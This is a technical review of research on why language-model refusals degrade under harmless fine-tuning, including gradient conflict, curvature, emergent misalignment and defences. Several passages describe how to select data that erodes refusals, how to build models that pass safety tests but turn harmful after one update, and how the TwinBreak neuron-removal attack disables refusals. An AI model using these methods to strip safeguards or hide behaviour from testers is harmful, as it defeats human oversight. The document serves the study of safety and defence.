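Fine-tuning on school mathematics or everyday instructions can move a model along the directions in weight space that its refusals depend on. If there are only a few such directions, almost none of a random step's length would lie along them. Fine-tuning steps are not random, but researchers disagree about what makes them move the model along these directions.

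A formula for one small step makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let Lₛ be the loss on harmful requests with refusals as the reference answers, gₛ its gradient and Hₛ its Hessian. A step d changes Lₛ by about

gₛᵀd + ½ dᵀHₛd

Gradient descent on harmless data takes the step d = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and η is the step size. The slope term, gₛᵀd, is positive when g and gₛ point in broadly opposite directions, so that lowering one loss raises the other. Researchers call this gradient conflict. The curvature term, ½ dᵀHₛd, is large if the step has a component along a stiff safety direction, even when the two gradients are at right angles, so harmless data could damage refusals even without gradient conflict.

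### Harmless examples with harmful gradients

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the cause in individual training examples. They computed a gradient for each example in Alpaca and Dolly and compared it with the gradients of harmful examples. If the gradients point the same way, training on the harmless example changes the weights much as training on a harmful one would. They then fine-tuned a model on the 100 examples from each dataset that ranked highest in this comparison.

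Fine-tuning on the top 100 examples from Alpaca produced a harmful-response rate of 46.6%, compared with only 4.9% for the top 100 from Dolly. The lowest-ranked examples also produced a high rate, although they should have been the safest. He and colleagues then changed the ranking to favour harmless examples whose gradients were close to those of harmful examples and far from those of safe ones. The rates rose to 66.5% for Alpaca and 53.3% for Dolly. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, but an example may still weaken refusals even if its gradient is unlike that of a harmful one.

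Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, proposed that the dangerous examples are outliers, outside the usual range of data for a safety-trained model. They started from the Self-Inf method, which scores an example by the size of its own gradient, and corrected it for length bias. A larger gradient moves the weights further, so outliers might do more damage even if they conflict with safety no more than other examples do.

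Guo and colleagues tested whether conflict is necessary. They used both teams' methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least with safety, then compared fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on them with fine-tuning it on 100 random examples. The table shows the harmful-response rates.

| Extra safety training | Before | Low conflict, He and colleagues' method | Low conflict, Guan and colleagues' method | Random examples |
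|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 examples | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. They call the damage comparable, which is loose, because the low-conflict examples did 9 to 29 points less damage in five of the six comparisons. The paper's other results for 100 random examples differ from these by less than 4 points, so noise probably doesn't explain the larger gaps. Still, every model fine-tuned on low-conflict examples answered more than half of the harmful requests, which gradient conflict, as these methods measure it, can't explain.

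One weakness of the test is that nearly every Alpaca example shows an assistant doing what someone asks, and ranking examples within Alpaca can't remove this shared feature. If learning to comply weakens refusals, even the lowest-ranked examples will weaken them. Seth and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training on general instructions weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals far more than training on mathematics did. A better test would choose examples from many datasets by how much they conflict with refusals, rather than by their rank within one dataset.

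The original safety training may also matter, because it determines what fine-tuning can conflict with. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that most defences overlook this original training.

### How a path can bend into sensitive directions

In February 2026, Springer and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning may start in a direction that doesn't affect refusals and then turn towards one that does, just as a ball rolling down a curved valley may start out moving south and end up moving east. This explanation requires neither conflict nor any overlap at the start.

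Let F be the Fisher matrix for refusals at the starting weights θ*, and let P be the projection onto its d stiffest directions. Let g and H be the gradient and the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at θ*. Springer and colleagues assume three things:

- Refusals are sensitive along few directions. Each of the d stiffest has a curvature of at least λ, and all the other curvatures add up to no more than a small number ε.
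- The starting direction almost misses them, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The path turns towards them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

In the last condition, H measures how the gradient changes as the weights move, so Hg is the change in the gradient per unit of movement along the gradient. P keeps the part of this change that lies along the sensitive directions, and F^½ makes the stiffer ones count more.

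Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous motion in which the weights move with velocity −g. Their acceleration is then Hg, because the gradient changes at the rate −Hg as the weights follow it. Expanding the path to second order gives

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

where t is the training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The term −tg contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. The other term contributes at least ½γt², so the displacement that matters for safety grows as t². The safety loss is half the square of this displacement, which gives

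½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −xeʸ. The direction of steepest descent is proportional to (1, x), so training starts along x but bends towards y as x grows, following the curve y = ½x². Suppose also that refusals depend only on y, and that the safety loss is ½y², which has a curvature of 1. The first step does no damage to refusals, but by the time x reaches 2, y has also reached 2, and the safety loss has risen by ½ × 2² = 2.

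### How much can bending explain?

Damage from bending grows as t⁴, so it builds very slowly at first. Springer and colleagues recognize that damage grows as t² when fine-tuning overlaps the sensitive directions from the start, and they set that case aside as the simpler one. But for small t, t² is much larger than t⁴. Suppose direct overlap moves the weights by 0.1t along the sensitive directions and bending moves them by 0.01t², in units where the curvature is 1.

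| Training time t (invented numbers) | Safety loss from direct overlap | Safety loss from bending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 |

Bending contributes less than direct overlap until t = 10. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any displacement at the start, because its lower bound is ½γt² minus a term proportional to εt, and this difference is negative for small t unless the initial overlap is exactly zero. Bending could well dominate a long fine-tuning run, but the theory gives no reason to think it dominates the first few steps.

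A fourth power is also not especially sudden. On a t⁴ curve, 90% of the loss comes in the last 44% of the run, compared with the last 68% on a t² curve. Either curve can produce an abrupt jump in the harmful-response rate, because a model keeps refusing until an answer becomes more likely than a refusal. The fastest collapse described so far took Llama 2 only five gradient steps, but those steps were on harmful examples, where direct overlap is expected.

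The proof also has a gap. Its quadratic formula for safety loss omits terms that grow with the cube of the distance the weights move. That distance is roughly proportional to t, so the omitted terms can be of order t³. For small t, this is larger than the t⁴ term, so the omitted terms could cancel the damage that the proof is supposed to guarantee.

To see how, suppose that refusals in the two-weight example depend on y − ½x² instead of y. At the starting point, the only sensitive direction is still y, its curvature is still 1, and all three conditions still hold. The path still bends into y, but the sensitive direction now turns with it. Because the path follows y = ½x², y − ½x² stays at zero and the refusals never change.

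In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider rotation of the sensitive directions and add the requirement that the steering be stronger than the rotation. That requirement would exclude this example. Their main text describes the effect of rotation as a minor correction, but without the extra requirement the three conditions don't guarantee any damage.

The theorem also describes idealized training. In practice, most optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately, so even the first step doesn't point exactly along the gradient. An update can therefore overlap the sensitive directions when the gradient doesn't, or miss them when the gradient does overlap them.

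The original paper calls the loss of safety under its conditions "structurally inevitable" and describes fragility as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. In June 2026, a reworded abstract appeared, apparently by mistake, in a listing for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a different paper with some of the same authors. The reworded abstract claims only that curvature *can* cause drift into sensitive directions and that the three conditions are "sufficient to guarantee degradation". This more modest claim is an improvement because nobody has shown that real fine-tuning usually meets the conditions. However, the two-weight example shows that the three conditions alone are not sufficient.

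### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, low-rank | Llama, all weights | Llama, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
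| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by He and colleagues' method | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

All fine-tuning made Qwen more harmful, but low-rank training on summaries or mathematics left Llama's score unchanged. The paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful is therefore too broad. The two Llama runs suggest that damage from harmless data is avoidable.

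To connect harmfulness with geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning. They estimated F from 100 safe answers. F is far too large to store, so they first used a random projection to compress each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers.

When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the openly harmful examples and the two kinds of bad advice had high overlap scores, while the ordinary harmless datasets had much lower ones. After low-rank updates, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. They suggest that these updates introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poorer guide. The score also did not separate the chosen Alpaca examples from the ordinary harmless data, although those examples made both models far more harmful. They attribute this to either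 noise from the projection or the variety of the data.

Noise could plausibly explain the Alpaca failure. Compressing two directions to 4,096 numbers typically changes their cosine similarity by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a smaller overlap would be indistinguishable from noise. But this failure matters more than a single exception usually would. Bad medical advice is harmful in itself, so direct overlap would explain its score without any bending. The chosen Alpaca examples have harmless content but still damage safety, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Qwen's mathematics run may be a second failure of this kind, since its harmfulness reached 3.42 and the paper groups mathematics with the low-overlap data.

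Even a perfect overlap score couldn't distinguish between the rival explanations, because it depends only on where the weights end up. They might have moved towards the sensitive directions from the first step or curved into them later. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2026 workshop paper by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, leaves the same question open. It found that the quadratic formula ½ΔᵀFΔ predicted the loss of safety in Llama 3 8B across 30 tasks with an R² of 0.991, which supports the formula but not any particular account of the path. The result is also consistent with the t⁴ law, which comes from putting a displacement that grows as t² into the same formula.

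A direct test would measure the initial overlap and the steering before fine-tuning begins. The third condition needs only the product Hg, and Granziol and Juarev computed many such products for models with around 100 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues say that the second-order calculation takes too much computation, which would be true of computing the whole of H. Given Hg, one gradient per refusal is enough to estimate how strongly the path turns towards the directions that matter for safety. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether those directions rotate as well.

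### Forgetting without conflict

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a study from a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, split the change in fine-tuning loss at each training step into its slope and curvature terms. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on mixtures of new data and pretraining data. They call the share of new data its concentration. Then, in a reversion phase, they trained the model on pretraining data and watched it lose what it had just learned.

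The curvature term was more important when the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated, and curvature along the reversion steps rose steadily with concentration. The model could therefore forget even when the gradients for the old and new data didn't conflict.

Part of this result is expected, because concentrated fine-tuning probably brings the model closer to a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, where the slope is zero and only curvature remains. That doesn't explain why the curvature rose. Guo and colleagues saw a similar rise for refusals near the output, though they measured it after fine-tuning had already caused damage.

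The workshop paper's findings support only part of Springer and colleagues' theory, although the paper presents them as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting. The experiment concerns the curvature of the loss on what the model is forgetting, which determines how much a given step raises that loss. The bending of the path depends on the curvature of the *new* loss, which determines where later steps go. If a reversion step meets high curvature immediately, it already has a component along a stiff direction, so the path does not need to bend. The experiment is therefore better evidence for direct overlap without gradient conflict, a possibility that both He and colleagues' account and Springer and colleagues' theory largely do not address.

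Pythia-70M is tiny and had no refusals to lose, so the comparison with safety is an analogy. The fine-tuned behaviour corresponds to refusals, and the pretraining data to harmless fine-tuning data. A safety dataset of only refusals would be very concentrated in this sense.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment poses a related problem. A model trained on bad financial advice often learns a general solution, in which it misbehaves on unrelated topics too. It could instead learn a narrow solution, in which it gives bad financial advice and otherwise behaves as before. Something about the general solution must make it easier for training to reach.

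Gradient descent may arrive at broad misalignment simply because this general solution is the easiest way to fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues from the same year, which found the general solution much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small weight change lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if it survives small perturbations of the weights.

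Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training to a different solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to move the model out of its current region of weight space. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more questions. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

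This is consistent with a general solution that is hard to avoid, but it is weak evidence that no good narrow solution exists, because a schedule changes the path the weights take without changing the training objective. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum or in different minima that are equally misaligned. They also used only low-rank updates, which matters here.

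In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. With low-rank updates, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. They also tracked a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The lowest-rank update moved the activations towards misalignment (cosine similarity 0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (−0.10).

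If fine-tuning favours the general solution because it requires a smaller weight change, penalising distance from the original weights should push full fine-tuning towards that solution. But when Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty, the misalignment stayed narrow. They propose that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the flawed code directly, so it uses a bad character that the model already represents, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the flaws themselves. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how close the training data are to the model's existing representation of bad behaviour. Their results come from one family of models, and some of the results come from a single training run.

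Low-rank updates were the more dangerous method here, but they preserved refusals much better than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Restricting the weight change may protect one safety behaviour while leaving another vulnerable.

These solutions may not be stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the responses in the two datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

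Broad misalignment also doesn't require the weights to move along one particular set of directions. Nadaf took the activation subspace whose removal during fine-tuning had prevented broad misalignment, and blocked weight changes that would alter the trained matrices' output along it. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, against 26.7% without the restriction. When Nadaf allowed changes *only* along the subspace, the rate was 11.5%, and the model learned the narrow task much less well. So changes along these directions can cause some misalignment, but training also produces it without them. As in the experiment with frozen weights, earlier layers may be giving the restricted matrices different inputs.

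## Can two models behave alike and differ in how easily their safety breaks?

Two models can give the same answer to every input and still react differently to the same fine-tuning. Many weight settings compute the same function, but the gradient depends on the weights, so fine-tuning can change two such models in very different ways.

### The smallest case

Consider a model that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

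f(x) = w₂w₁x

The output depends only on the product of the weights, so the settings w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 compute the same function. Switching between them is a function-preserving reparametrisation, a change to the weights that alters no output.

The loss is e²/2, where the error e is the output minus the target. For each weight, the gradient is ewx and the curvature is w²x², where w is the *other* weight. The table gives the values for x = 1 and e = 1.

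| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for w₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for w₂ | 1 | 10 |
| Curvature for w₁ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature for w₂ | 1 | 100 |
| Output after one training step of size 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the second version, the gradients differ by a factor of 100 and the curvatures by a factor of 10,000. The same training step barely changes the first model, but in the second it sets w₂ to zero, so the model outputs zero for every input.

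The same is true of larger networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) did this to randomly chosen units in image classifiers, with factors that varied around ten. The rescaled networks initially computed the same functions as before, but gradient descent trained them much less well. Llama models don't use ReLUs, but in their feed-forward blocks one matrix can similarly be scaled up and another scaled down without changing the output.

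*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) lists reordering and rescaling the hidden units as changes that preserve a network's function. Reordering only relabels the axes of weight space, so the curvatures stay the same and training proceeds as before. Rescaling stretches some axes and shrinks others.

### Sharp minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks in flat minima, where the loss stays low for some distance around, do better on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used rescaling to argue that most definitions of flatness can't support this claim. They showed that any minimum with some curvature in a ReLU network can be rescaled into one that computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. In the two-weight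 example with zero error, the largest eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 in the first version and 100.01 in the second. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once.

Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead doesn't help. The pairs of weights whose product lies between 0.99 and 1.01 form a strip that gets thinner as one weight grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. Every minimum is infinitely flat by this measure, as Dinh and colleagues prove for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

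In their other argument, the weights stay the same but the units change. Suppose that a different model has two weights that don't interact, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01. If we measure the first weight in tenths and the second in tens, both curvatures become 1, and the model no longer looks sloppy. Transtrum and colleagues make the same point about sloppy models in general, noting that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any matrix with only positive eigenvalues without changing the predictions.

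### What the replies repair

One reply is to measure each step relative to the weights it changes. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the output to 1.21 in the balanced model and 2.02 in the unbalanced one, but raising both weights by 10% gives 1.21 in each. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) scale random directions this way for each filter. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output of a layer. Safety landscapes use a coarser version with one scale per layer.

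Li and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier trained with small and large batches. On an unscaled plot, the small-batch solution looked wider. When they added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution looked wider instead, although small batches did better on new images in both cases. The unscaled plots mostly reflected the size of the weights. On scaled plots, the large-batch solutions looked slightly sharper, in line with their higher test error.

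Scaling removes differences that come from multiplying a whole layer or filter by a constant, but a transformer's weights can also change in other ways without changing its output. For example, an attention head can mix and stretch the numbers it uses to match tokens, provided that another matrix undoes the change. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that this is why earlier sharpness measures predicted transformers' performance on new data so poorly. Their measure treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point, and they report that it correlates strongly with performance on new data in text and image classification.

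*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) offers another reply. It proposes a norm based on θᵀFθ, where θ is the list of weights and F is the Fisher matrix, which is computed from the model's output probabilities. If the small model predicts a bell curve of variance 1 centred on its output, this quantity is (2w₁w₂x)², or 4 in both versions. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the norm, but the norm is a single number for the whole model and doesn't show which directions are stiff.

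The eigenvalues of F would give that information, but they are 0 and 2 in the balanced version and 0 and 100.01 in the other. They differ even though the outputs are identical, because an eigenvalue measures the change in output for a step of a given length in the weights, and rescaling changes how far the weights must move to have a given effect.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows how to make eigenvalues independent of the weights' units. The method is to choose a matrix G that defines distance in weight space, convert it along with the weights whenever the units change, and use the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H instead of those of the Hessian H. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix as G, but its experiments keep only the diagonal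 of that matrix, so the results are only approximately independent of the units.

Using the Fisher matrix F as G wouldn't help to find sloppy directions. When a model fits its data perfectly, F equals the Hessian H, so every eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is 1 if the inverse exists. In large networks it usually doesn't, because F has zero eigenvalues. Kristiadi and colleagues note that people usually add a small constant to F's diagonal to make it invertible.

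For refusals, it is more useful to divide the safety curvature along a weight change by the curvature along the same change on ordinary text. Both curvatures describe the same pair of models, so the units of the weights cancel. The invented direction with curvatures of 50 and 0.001 has a ratio of 50,000 in any units. Whether that direction counts as sloppy does depend on the units, because a direction is sloppy only relative to other directions.

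A theory of why models do well on new data shouldn't depend on how the weights are scaled, because performance depends only on the function the model computes. That dependence is less of a problem in a theory of fragility. Fine-tuning changes the stored weights directly, so the model with unbalanced weights is easier to break.

### A theorem about tests

Developers mostly test a model's safety by sending it requests and reading its answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), proves that no amount of such testing can guarantee that a model will stay safe after an update.

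A forbidden pair is an input and an output that the model must not give for it. A model is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust to an update dataset if it still produces none after one step of gradient descent on that dataset, whatever the step size. Under mild conditions, static alignment doesn't imply robustness, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, even with unlimited queries. This theorem holds for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update dataset, including an entirely harmless one.

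The proof extends the two-weight example to matrices. Suppose that a network ends in two linear layers, so that its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, the weights W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ give the same output, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. Now take one gradient step of size η on an example x with error e. The output for another input x₀ becomes

f(x₀) − ηe [ (x·x₀) W₂SW₂ᵀ + xᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ ] + a term that doesn't depend on A

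where S = AAᵀ. The output before the step doesn't depend on S, but the output after it does. Bakman and colleagues show that, with at least two hidden units, some choice of A makes the new output equal any chosen value, including a forbidden one. If A is a rotation, S is the identity matrix and nothing changes, so the effect comes entirely from stretching.

The last expression in the brackets measures how similar the two inputs are in the hidden layer. Training on one input also changes the output for inputs that are similar to it there, and stretching the hidden layer changes which inputs are similar.

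For example, suppose the model's output is a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is positive. The hidden layer has two units, which take the values 1 and 1 on a harmless request and 1 and −1 on a harmful one. With output weights of 0.5 and 0, both requests score 0.5, so the model refuses both. A developer who wants the model to answer the harmless request trains it on that request for one step of size 0.01 towards a score of −0.5.

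| Version (invented numbers) | Hidden values, harmless request | Hidden values, harmful request | Harmful request's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First unit stretched tenfold | 10, 1 | 10, −1 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| Second unit stretched tenfold | 1, 10 | 1, −10 | 0.5 | 1.49 |

For any given request, all three versions give the same score before the update. Afterwards, the original still refuses the harmful request, the second version answers it, and the third refuses it more firmly than before.

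A second theorem concerns how much bad behaviour a model can hide. Each forbidden output that appears after the update adds one linear equation, and each hidden unit adds one unknown, so a layer with a few thousand units could hide a few thousand forbidden outputs if it also receives enough input features. This capacity grows linearly with the width of the layer, without limit.

Bakman and colleagues also built versions of two open language models that passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy but failed them after a single gradient step on harmless data. To measure how much hidden behavior a model could hold, they counted how many random sequences they could hide in it until an update revealed them. The number rose roughly in proportion to the rank of the low-rank update they used, which ranged from 2 to 16. This supports a link with the number of trainable weights. The experiment doesn't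 test the effect of model size, because it used a single model with three billion weights, though they describe the result as growth with model scale.

### Does ordinary training produce such models?

The theorem proves that fragile twins exist, and the experiment shows that people can build something similar. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces either.

The paper's definition of robustness is also very strict. In the linear network used in the proof, the output for x₀ changes continuously as the step gets longer and eventually passes through a range of values, so almost any network would produce some forbidden output at some step size. More worryingly, the construction works for a step size chosen in advance, however small.

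Training seems unlikely to reach an extreme rescaling by accident. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along continuous changes that preserve the loss. In the two-weight model, gradient descent in very small steps therefore keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. That quantity is 0 for the balanced version and 99.99 for the other, so this kind of training can't turn one into the other. Weight decay moves the weights towards balance, because the balanced version has the smallest sum of squares for a given product. Larger steps and other optimizers can change w₁² − w₂², but there is no obvious reason why they would produce the particular stretch that the theorem requires.

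The proof also assumes squared error, plain gradient descent and an update to only the last two layers, although Bakman and colleagues expect it to extend to other losses. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, initially moves every weight by about the same amount. With a step of 0.01, Adam would bring the balanced model's output to 0.98 and the unbalanced model's to 0.90. The models would still differ, but by much less than under gradient descent.

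One fine-tuning step on 32 harmless examples did fairly little damage to the safety of the unmodified language models in the experiment. Llama 3.2 3B's rate of safe responses to AdvBench requests fell from 97.5% to 97.3%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. Harmless fine-tuning usually takes more than one step to seriously weaken a model's safety.

Milder differences arise in ordinary training. Guo and colleagues gave two Llama models extra safety training, one with fewer safety examples than the other. Both refused every harmful request in the test, but the same harmless fine-tuning weakened the safety of the model with fewer examples much more. The two models don't compute the same function, and a harder test might have distinguished them before the fine-tuning. But a developer who relied on the original test would have considered them equally safe.

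### What access to the weights adds

Testers can check for this fragility by updating a copy of the model and testing it again. They don't always need access to the weights, since some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights are private. But they have to guess which updates matter. The proof tailors each fragile model to one dataset and one step size, so a tester who tries different data may miss the fragility.

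Someone with the weights can screen many more updates. The dot product of the gradient for a candidate dataset and the gradient for refusals estimates how much a small training step on that dataset would weaken refusals. The tester has to compute the refusal gradient only once, and could then check thousands of datasets and run the full test on those predicted to weaken refusals most. But the estimate covers only a short step, and the damage from longer training may depend on curvature and on how the training path bends.

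Someone with access to the weights can also look for unusual scaling and remove it. Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1 and 1 in the small model changes no output but makes the model much harder to break. Neyshabur and colleagues note that one can rebalance a ReLU network so that all its hidden units have incoming weights of the same overall size. Rebalancing a language model before fine-tuning could remove some fragility that comes purely from how its weights are scaled.

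The fragile language models that Bakman and colleagues built don't rely on an exact reparametrisation, so their outputs probably differ from a robust model's on some inputs. A sufficiently thorough behavioural test could in principle expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that the builder of such a model could make it pass any fixed set of tests.

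## Does changing the geometry make safety last longer?

If refusals break easily because they depend on a few stiff directions, changing that dependence should make them last longer. Some researchers have tried to lower the curvature around the safety-trained weights or to make refusals depend on more parts of the network. Others have tried to stop fine-tuning from changing the weights in ways that weaken refusals. These defences also test the explanation, but a defence can work for reasons unrelated to the geometry.

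### Flattening with random steps

Zeroth-order optimization trains a model without computing gradients. It moves the weights a short distance β along a random direction v, then equally far the opposite way, and uses the difference between the two losses to decide how far to go along v:

[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

On average, zeroth-order steps lower the mean loss over a small region of weights around θ. How much a random change to the weights raises the loss depends on the average curvature, so zeroth-order training on safety examples favours weights where the safety loss has low average curvature.

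In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on safety data for 100 ordinary steps, then took ten zeroth-order steps in the four layers where noise and rounding raised the safety loss most. The table shows how many HarmBench requests drew a response that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

| Disturbance | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After ten zeroth-order steps |
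|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Noise in the weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

The ordinary training produced most of the improvement, but also most of the decline in general performance. It raised average loss on Wikipedia text by 0.13 and lowered accuracy on 11 general tasks from 67.8% to 66.5%. The zeroth-order steps changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, and their benefit was mostly small too. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so a difference of one point is about three requests.

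Extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit, because ten zeroth-order steps did better than ten additional ordinary steps. Flatness probably doesn't explain it either. Liu and colleagues didn't measure curvature, and applying the same ten zeroth-order steps to layers chosen by Wanda, the pruning method, raised harmful responses from 8.3% to 12.0% when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. The choice of layers clearly mattered a lot, and Liu and colleagues chose theirs partly by sensitivity to rounding, when rounding was also one of the tests.

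Even if this kind of flattening succeeds, it might not help against fine-tuning, which their tests did not include. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights has a safety curvature of 100 in ten stiff directions and 0.000001 in all the others, which are sloppy. The stiff directions contribute 1,000 to the total curvature and the sloppy ones contribute 8,000. Halving the curvature of the sloppy directions would lower the average by 44%, but a step along a stiff direction would damage refusals just as much as before. Training a model under random noise to enlarge its basin has the same limitation.

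Guo and colleagues did test flattening against fine-tuning, but the benefit of their method, ASAM, mostly shrank with more data.

### Spreading refusals over more neurons

Several attacks disable refusals by removing a few neurons, the individual units of a network's layers. One, TwinBreak, runs a model on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It finds the 1% of neurons whose activity differs most between the two, sets their weights to zero, and repeats this up to five times.

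In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) turn this attack into a training method. They use TwinBreak to find a model's safety neurons, then gradually remove them, starting with the most important, while training the weakened model to prefer safe answers. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of these neurons, and the researchers then put them back.

The next table shows the results for four models. The scores run from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific, convincing and harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmful requests reworded as jailbreaks that the models answered.

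| Model | TwinBreak, five rounds | TwinBreak, 15 rounds, after training | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

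The 15-round attack is the hardest of these tests because it lets the attacker search the retrained model for new safety neurons and remove three times as many. It did only a little better than the standard attack. The models lost little general ability. MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and no model refused more than 4% of harmless prompts.

In a control experiment on Gemma, the same training without removing any neurons lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and removing random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Ordinary preference training therefore accounts for about 40% of the full method's improvement. The rest comes from removing the right neurons, which is good evidence that the original model relied too heavily on a small group of them.

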